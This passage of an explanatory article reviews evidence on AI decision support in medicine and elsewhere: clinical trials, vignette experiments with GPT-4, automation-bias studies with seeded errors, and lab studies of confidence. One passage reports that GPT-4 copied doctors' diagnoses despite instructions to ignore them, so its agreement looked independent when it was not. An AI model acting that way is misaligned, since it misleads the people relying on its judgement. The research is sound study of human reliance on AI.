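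Kawamoto and colleagues report that the experiments that directly tested features supported three of them: asking clinicians for a reason when they reject advice, sharing the recommendations with patients, and giving clinicians regular feedback on their performance. Wording the advice more strongly, making it more specific or citing research to support it made little difference.

Of the features in the table, demanding a reason has the most consistent support. Kwan and colleagues also found an association between this feature and an extra gain of 4.8 points (0.1 to 9.6). Letting clinicians carry out the recommended action directly from the alert was associated with an extra 4.4 points (0.9 to 7.9). But neither feature remained in their final model, which considered several predictors together. The 2013 review's odds ratio of 11 for demanding a reason is also very imprecise (1.98 to 63.72).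 If half of systems succeed without the feature, that interval implies that between 66% and 98% would succeed with it.

David Lobach, who co-wrote the 2005 review that identified four key features, discussed the 2013 results in an editorial, *The road to effective clinical decision support* (2013). He asks whether researchers now understand what makes decision support effective and answers "no", adding that knowledge of the field may even have gone backwards. Seven years later, Kwan and colleagues still described worthwhile improvement as "largely a case of trial and error" and called for future trials to compare different designs directly.

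### Trials of AI-based support

Most systems in these reviews followed rules that people had written. Newer reviews of software that learns from data find a similar gap, with some exceptions.

The largest review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), covers 31 randomized trials. In 22 of them (71%), AI significantly improved the main outcome, but this was usually a process measure. For example, all six trials that measured how long a procedure took found that AI made it faster. The count also gives every trial the same weight, so a British trial of AI-equipped stethoscopes, which supplied 1.55 million of the review's 1.69 million patients, counts as much as a trial in which 37 health professionals took ultrasound images faster with AI. The British trial found no increase in new diagnoses of heart failure (ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02).

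Only three of the 31 trials had a main outcome such as death, a new vascular event (a stroke, for example) or the return of a disease, but all three reported a benefit. Ong and colleagues also pooled three trials of software that advises doctors on the basis of medical images. Major events such as heart attacks occurred in 3.2% of patients with AI and 4.3% without it (relative risk 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.96). This would be an important benefit, but the result stops being statistically significant if any one of the three trials is left out, and the researchers rate their certainty as low.

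Results in intensive care are similar. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomized trials, five of which tested AI. Eight trials improved at least one process measure, and two reported fewer deaths. Those two tested software that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate, in one case from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

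The evidence from primary care is weaker. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of AI published by the end of 2025, before the results of the AI Consult trial appeared. Two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In the trial on muscle and joint pain, a measure of patients' ability to function favoured usual care.

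These reviews provide little evidence about language models, which only one of the 31 heart trials tested. Researchers also seldom measure what matters to patients. According to BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *New findings on the use of AI in medicine*, a team reviewed more than 2,500 studies of AI in treatment and found only 19 publications with the necessary information on benefits and harms to patients.

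Decision support can probably save lives in some settings. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, describes an American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with AI support. *The effectiveness of computerised decision support on antibiotic use in hospitals* gives a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.85 (0.75 to 0.96) for software that advises hospitals on antibiotics. In the five studies that met the stricter design standards of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, the ratio was 0.88 (0.75 to 1.04). That interval includes 1, which means no effect, but the estimate is close to the pooled one, so the stricter studies do not contradict the others.

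Several of these favourable results concern serious infections, where the right treatment given early can save the patient's life. Kidney alerts have no such treatment to prompt, and the evidence on them conflicts. *Effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcome* pools five studies of decision support for acute kidney injury and finds fewer deaths (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.75 to 0.99), but results varied considerably between the studies, and the first kidney alert trial found no difference in deaths overall.

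### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a useful tool can have a small effect. Clinicians make 1,000 decisions and would get 100 wrong without help. The tool gives the right advice on 80 of those 100, and users accept it in 40 cases. One in ten of the corrected decisions changes what happens to the patient. The tool also gives wrong advice on 45 of the 900 decisions that users would have got right. Users accept the wrong advice in 9 cases, and one in ten of those also changes what happens to the patient.

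| | Decisions wrong without help | Decisions right without help |
|---|---|---|
| Number out of 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Tool advises a change | 80, for the better | 45, for the worse |
| User accepts | 40 | 9 |
| Result changes for the patient | 4 bad outcomes prevented | 0.9 bad outcomes caused |

Per 1,000 decisions, the number of right decisions rises from 900 to 931, and the net gain is 3.1 bad outcomes prevented. A study that graded decisions would report an improvement of 3.1 percentage points, while one that followed patients would report 0.31 points. The second figure is close to the median in the 2020 review, but this is not evidence that the example is realistic, because many other combinations of numbers would give the same result.

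The calculation can be written as

net gain per 1,000 = 1,000 × *k* × [*w* × *c* × *a* − (1 − *w*) × *e* × *b*]

where

- *w* is the share of decisions that are wrong without help (0.1);
- *c* is the share of those on which the tool gives right advice (0.8);
- *a* is the share of that right advice that users accept (0.5);
- *e* is the share of right decisions on which the tool gives wrong advice (0.05);
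- *b* is the share of that wrong advice that users accept (0.2);
- *k* is the share of changed decisions that change the result (0.1).

The benefit is several shares multiplied together, so it can be small even if none of them is close to zero. Changing one share at a time shows how much each cause of lost benefit matters.

### Five causes of lost benefit

The tool had little room to improve decisions because users were already right in 900 of the 1,000 cases. If they had been wrong 300 times instead of 100, the same tool with the same rates of acceptance would prevent a net 11.3 bad outcomes. If they had been wrong fewer than about 24 times, it would do more harm than good, so a tool that helps beginners could harm experts. This pattern fits the larger gains that Kwan and colleagues found where few patients had been receiving the recommended care.

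In the example, the tool's advice matches 855 decisions that were already right, so most of its good advice tells users nothing new. Even users who are wrong may already have the information the tool provides. Kwan and colleagues describe a doctor who is about to prescribe a powerful antibiotic to a very sick patient. A pop-up lists the drug's approved uses, but this doesn't address the doctor's worry that the patient will get worse. Kwan and colleagues think hospitals often choose alerts because they are easy to install, without asking what is causing the problem.

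A more accurate tool does not remove this obstacle. If the tool in the example gave right advice on 95 of the 100 wrong decisions instead of 80, and users still accepted half of it, the net gain would rise only from 3.1 to about 3.9. Kwan and colleagues expected AI to have the same limit, because even an excellent algorithm's advice usually has to reach the clinician through an alert.

Some of the benefit is lost because users never see the advice or reject it. Users did not act on 40 of the 80 useful corrections. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) names low use by clinicians as a possible reason so many systems fail to improve the outcomes they target. In the AI Consult trial, clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts.

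Getting users to accept more advice is only a partial solution. If they accepted everything the tool said, they would make all 80 corrections but also all 45 mistakes, and the net gain would be 3.5, barely more than before. If they made all 80 corrections but still accepted only 9 of the mistakes, the net gain would be 7.1. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on helping users tell good advice from bad.

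Nine out of ten corrected decisions made no difference to the patient. Some patients would have recovered anyway, and some recommended treatments have little effect. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings* adds that results often depend on whether patients follow the treatment and on how severe their disease is. It accepts process measures as useful, but recommends that researchers at least confirm that the process they measure affects patients.

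In the 2020 review, the largest average gain was in documentation (7.1 points) and the smallest in prescribing (4.4 points). The intervals overlap, but if the difference is real, software has the most effect on record-keeping, which usually affects the patient's health less directly than the choice of drug. A tool aimed at more consequential decisions would help patients more. If one changed decision in five affected the patient instead of one in ten, the net gain in the example would double to 6.2.

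**Harm from wrong advice.** Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of a hard-to-dismiss alert that warned doctors against combining warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them instead. The alert did very well on this process measure, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. The warning was sound in general but wrong for these patients, and making it hard to dismiss led doctors to obey it but also made the mistake harder for them to correct.

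The example assumes that a mistake caused by the tool is no more likely to affect the patient than a correction is, which may be too favourable to the tool. If half of the 9 mistakes led to bad outcomes, that would be 4.5 bad outcomes, more than the 4 that the corrections prevented. Patients would then be slightly worse off with the tool, even though clinicians still made 31 more right decisions per 1,000.

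## Experiments with doctors and patients on simulated cases

It is hard to measure in a clinic how often people accept good and bad advice, because experts may disagree, even afterwards, about which advice was good. Researchers therefore use simulated cases (vignettes), which are written descriptions of patients with answers that experts agreed on in advance.

In a typical experiment, all participants work through the same cases, and researchers randomly choose who may use an AI. Graders then score the answers with a rubric, without knowing who had access to the AI. Because no patient can get hurt, researchers can deliberately put mistakes into the AI's advice, which would be unethical in a clinic.

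### GPT-4 and difficult diagnoses

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps.

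The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher (95% interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 also worked through the cases on its own. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (95% interval 2 to 30).

The doctors may never have seen answers as good as those the researchers got from the model. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and pasted in the whole case with the questions, while the doctors received no training in prompting. So the doctors might not have done better by handing in the model's answers instead of combining them with their own judgement. The model's 92% also comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

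All 22 doctors whose conversations survived had used the chatbot, so the benefit was lost somewhere between opening it and writing the answer. The doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

People with less medical knowledge can gain much more from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, who put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without one. In one case, a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without one did.

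### Deciding what to do next

A patient may have several reasonable treatment options, whereas a diagnosis often has a single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, and repeated scans for someone who does not have long to live. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) tested 92 doctors on five cases of this kind, giving them new information in stages. Expert panels had written rubrics that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable.

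Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. These scores look low because the rubrics were so comprehensive, and there was no pass mark. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, or about one and a half points on the paper's sample case, which has a 23-point rubric. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case (13.4 minutes versus 11.5, before adjustment). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the doctors who used it did about as well as the model.

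The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics gave credit for right answers but took nothing off for wrong ones, so a doctor who wrote more had more chances to score. Scores tended to rise by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

It isn't clear which of the two estimates is better. If GPT-4 made answers longer by reminding doctors of useful steps, such as arranging a follow-up test, adjusting for length removes part of a real gain. If it only encouraged doctors to add plausible items, the unadjusted estimate is too high. In a separate check for dangerous answers, one of the researchers, who did not know which doctors had GPT-4, judged that 7.7% of the responses written with it could lead to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

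*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that the two trials may have had different results because of the task, the available information, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. Scoring is a plausible reason, because the diagnosis trial allowed only three diagnoses per case, so doctors had less to gain from writing more. The results may not conflict, though, because the interval in the diagnosis trial includes a gain of 6.5 points, although the two rubrics measure different things.

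### Letting the AI answer first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to make GPT-4 more useful by changing how doctors worked with it. They reused the six cases and the rubric from the diagnosis trial. Their version of the model analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and criticised the diagnoses in both. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first and could then revise it.

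Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before answering, 82% when they saw it after giving a first answer, and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The 75% is the average for the first answers of the 43 doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. Those doctors had a second chance at every case, and some might have improved just by looking again.

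Everett and colleagues credit the gain to their design, because plain GPT-4 had barely helped doctors with the same cases a year earlier. But the two studies used different volunteers, and the later ones had more experience with generative AI. Including a group that used the ordinary chatbot in the same trial would have shown whether the design caused the gain.

The order made no clear difference to the total score, but it did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on those parts (1.1 to 16), which account for only 4 of the rubric's 19 points but are what a patient would notice. These doctors may have found the advice more persuasive because they had not yet committed to an answer, which helps only when the advice is good. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment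 in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answer along with the case, and it seems to have been influenced by that answer despite instructions to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor may therefore take the AI's agreement as independent support when the AI has partly copied the doctor's answer.

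At least 96% of the doctors in each group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. But when doctors answered first and then saw the recommendations, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The survey asked about the tool in general, so we don't know whether the doctors also felt more confident in the 12 cases where they did worse.

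### Mistakes planted in the advice

The trials described so far gave doctors the model's unaltered output, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would catch planted errors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them were offered recommendations with a deliberate error in three cases, and the other half were offered the originals. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

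Doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (the preprint's interval is 8.3 to 19.7). Fuller writing cannot fully explain the gap, because doctors who received the errors also had the right first-choice diagnosis in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

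The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, which the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, defines as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice, so part of the gap may be help that one group missed rather than harm that it suffered. Suppose the groups scored 85% and 57% on the three cases with errors. The harm then depends on how doctors would have done alone:

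| Score without advice | Gain from right advice | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 28 points | none |
| 71% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 85% | none | 28 points |

Wrong AI advice is likely to do some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

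Even so, automation bias may not be the cause, because wrong information from any source might have the same effect. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken note from a colleague will probably also do worse than one who reads a correct note. If so, the trial shows that doctors can be misled, but not that they trust machines too much.

To separate the two explanations, a trial would need four groups, given either right or wrong advice that they believed came from either the AI or a human colleague. The advice would have to be worded identically for both sources. If performance dropped more from right to wrong advice when participants thought it came from the AI, that would be evidence of automation bias. If the drop were the same for both sources, wrong information alone would explain it. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of the drop came from wrong advice doing harm rather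 than right advice helping.

The reason the doctor was misled makes no difference to the patient, but it affects what might help. Warnings about AI make sense if doctors trust it more than other sources of advice. If doctors are misled by bad advice from any source, they need better ways of checking all of it. The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every doctor had received it, but it does show that the training was not enough to protect them.

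Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose output again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, calculated from the output of three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

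The ratings gave doctors information about which advice to doubt, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that they came to trust AI less in general. The method may also work less well on an AI's natural mistakes. Other models can easily contradict an error a researcher inserted, but they may make the same mistake as ChatGPT and would then give it a green light.

### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have less knowledge to check its advice against than doctors do, and they have to work out which symptoms to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied such use with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as one about a persistent headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to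 calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

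| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | no clear difference from people using a model |

The control group's 47% is a rough calculation from the odds ratio that Bean and colleagues report. The group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models (1.45 to 2.13), and the calculation assumes that a third of the model users named one. The models could identify a relevant condition nearly every time, but people who consulted them did worse than people who looked things up in the usual way.

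People had less to gain from the models' advice about the level of care. The models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time, so even people who received and followed the same advice would have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations when participants described the scenario in their own words, compared with 95% when given the full text. Many participants then left the condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

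The first loss was partly due to missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. The user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited the model's answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

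The second loss occurred because participants could not tell which suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

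Exam questions and simulated patients would have missed these problems. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so they apparently can't replace human participants in these tests.

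The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on the written scenarios. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge would not help much if the user still left out the important symptom, but follow-up questions like a doctor's might draw out some of what users omit.

### From written cases to real patients

Doctors working from a written case also skip much of their normal work, because other clinicians have already examined the patient, chosen the tests and summarised the findings. GPT-4's 92% depended on that summary. The experiment with the public suggests how much can go wrong when users have to decide what to include.

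The seeded errors were also far more common than the errors most users would meet in practice. If wrong advice lowers the score on a case by 28 points, errors in half the cases lower the average score by 14 points, but errors in one case out of twenty lower it by only 1.4. A tool with the lower error rate could easily do more good than harm overall. But doctors who have seen the AI be right a hundred times in a row may check it less carefully, an effect that an experiment with six cases is too short to show. Each rare error would then do more harm than the trial suggests.

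Doctors may be less careful with simulated cases than with patients because mistakes harm no one. They also have fewer distractions. In the diagnosis trial, they spent about nine minutes on a typical case, with no patients waiting. The results could therefore overstate or understate how readily doctors accept bad advice in a clinic.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for such copying in real care. The researchers compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not, and a classification program could barely distinguish them. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the AI's assessments directly. But the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the AI's good suggestions along with its bad ones. Similar notes cannot show whether the doctors did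 this or used good judgement, because nobody had settled the right answers for these real patients in advance.

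## Laboratory experiments on AI advice and confidence

Experiments outside medicine mostly use puzzles and quiz questions with undisputed answers, so researchers know when the AI's advice was wrong. They can also ask participants how sure they are before and after seeing the advice. The drawback is that participants have little at stake beyond a small payment.

### Answering in stages

If people with an AI are both more accurate and more confident than people without one, the AI's answer may have caused one change and its explanation the other. To separate the two, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each. Every puzzle was a grid of shapes with one missing, and it had three stages:

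1. The person chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
2. The AI's answer appeared, and the person could revise both.
3. An explanation appeared, and the person could revise both again. It was either a written argument or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the AI.

Participants earned more for right answers, and the screen said that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

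| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about 13 percentage points but barely changed their confidence. Adding the explanation then raised their confidence without improving accuracy. If the AI was right on 76% of these puzzles too, people would have done far better by copying it every time. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that they would accept a conflicting answer by about 42%.

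Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point among 27 people. Some of that rise may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, and there was no comparison group that took a third look without an explanation.

### Confidence under good and bad advice

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about short online videos. One group had only the videos. A second could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. A third had the same assistant, but in the last of three rounds it gave plausible false answers without warning.

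People often answered without watching the part of the video they needed. In those cases, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points, depending on video length. When the assistant gave false answers, their accuracy fell to about 20%. But average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, with only a slight drop among people who had not watched.

Confidence this high had little room to rise, so the experiment is a weak test of whether good advice makes people surer. It is better evidence that bad advice doesn't make them less sure. The figures for people who skipped the video are less certain than the rest because participants chose whether to watch.

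Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, accuracy fell to about 31% when a chatbot gave faulty advice, but having the chatbot still made people more confident. Shaw and Nave found that faulty advice still lowered accuracy when they changed the time limit or the incentives.

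Greater confidence can also be partly justified. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were more confident than those without, but also better calibrated. When novices with access said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% in the control group. Both groups were still far too confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in two experiments with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first, people using a language model scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

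These results are compatible if confidence depends mainly on having plausible advice, while accuracy depends on whether the advice is right. The same level of confidence could then be justified with one tool and far too high with another.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people in five groups, found no clear effect of AI on people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

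### When explanations help

Explanations did improve accuracy in another of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, choosing the questions so that the AI was right on exactly six. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and three of the four groups saw something more:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Right overall |
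|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, and only the group that saw the AI's explanations scored higher. The explanations helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, but people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

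A similar experiment with 100 people and visual puzzles gave a different result. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, with no clear difference between the kinds of support. Those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this gap may be due to chance.

One likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can check a description of abstract shapes. But each group had only 20 people, so the size of the benefit on the logic questions is uncertain.

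Explanations may be riskier when a question has no agreed answer. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people whether news articles leaned left, right or neither, before and after showing them GPT-4's label and reasons. People became more confident whether or not the label matched the publisher's usual classification. The odds that they changed their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. An article can differ from its publisher's usual slant, so the experiment can't show whether those changes were improvements.

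### Why a less accurate AI can help more

Suppose a person can answer 55 of 100 questions correctly. One AI gets 66 right but sounds equally sure of every answer, so the person can do no better than copy it and score 66. Another AI gets 55 right and is confident in exactly those 55. The person can copy those 55 answers and answer the other 45 questions alone. If the person is as accurate on those 45 as on the rest, they get about 25 right, for a total of 80. If the person and the AI find the same questions hard, the gain is smaller.

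Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out the best result for an AI whose confidence is an imperfect guide. The person should copy the AI whenever its confidence shows that it is more likely to be right than they are. If the person is equally sure of every answer and perfectly calibrated, their accuracy with the AI is

*h* × [*a* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

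where *r* = (logit *h* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. Here *h* is the person's accuracy alone, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and logit *x* means ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The AI's confidence, also converted to logits, is higher on average when it is right than when it is wrong, and *d* is that difference in standard deviations. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The first term covers the questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those on which they copy a right answer from the AI.

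Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, said which of four colours was the most common, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. Each person got advice from one of five simulated AIs. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The fifth was right 55% of the time, but its confidence separated them almost perfectly. The last column of this table applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time.

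| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four more accurate AIs did. Two groups slightly exceeded the formula's figure, which is possible because they were right a little more than 55% of the time without AI and because real people are surer of some answers than others.

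Participants saw the right answer after every round, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely get such feedback. Users may also seldom have to choose between an accurate AI and one that signals its errors well. Among the 102 versions of open language models that Li and Steyvers examined, the more accurate ones usually signalled their errors better too (the correlation was 0.84 on one set of questions).

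The confidence an AI displays can also change how sure people are when they later work alone. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised first with the right answers shown, then with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test with neither. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw the AI's verdicts without probabilities.

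Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two. All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. So the cautious display mainly made people less sure, and they did not get better at recognizing the cells than the other groups did.

That helped because they had been much too sure. At the start, nearly half of their judgements were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. The same display might make a well-calibrated person underconfident. A user who took its cautious figures literally would also trust the AI's answers less than they deserved.

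### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

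Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned people to one of these two conditions. Its fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, which made persuasion harder. The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Right answers revealed | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
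|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

People relied less on the bad assistant only if they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the assistant had no clear effect on how much people relied on it, even though the instructions warned that it might be wrong and asked people to think critically.

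Participants were less likely to accept the assistant's claims when they were false. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with participants who received no feedback, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting some false claims did not lead them to trust the assistant less later.

The conversations also raised confidence without improving accuracy. In the first experiment, average confidence in the answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues treat 0% confidence as complete uncertainty between the two options, so these figures correspond to stated probabilities of about 60% and 88%. Part of the rise may not be due to the assistant. The researchers had picked a question on which each person had been unusually unsure, so people would probably have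 given a higher figure if they had simply been asked again.

A fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human participants who received the same instructions to persuade. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of people advised by the model adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. This difference doesn't show that people trust advice more because it comes from a machine, since nobody told the people being advised which kind of adviser they had, and the model's messages were about four times as long. About half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the others (51% against 47%).

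The experiments exaggerate the everyday danger, because an ordinary assistant is right far more often than the one in the experiments and isn't told to argue for falsehoods. Their finding about feedback applies more widely, because people often ask an AI about things they can't check and may never learn whether the advice was right.

### Whether people with AI beat people or AI alone

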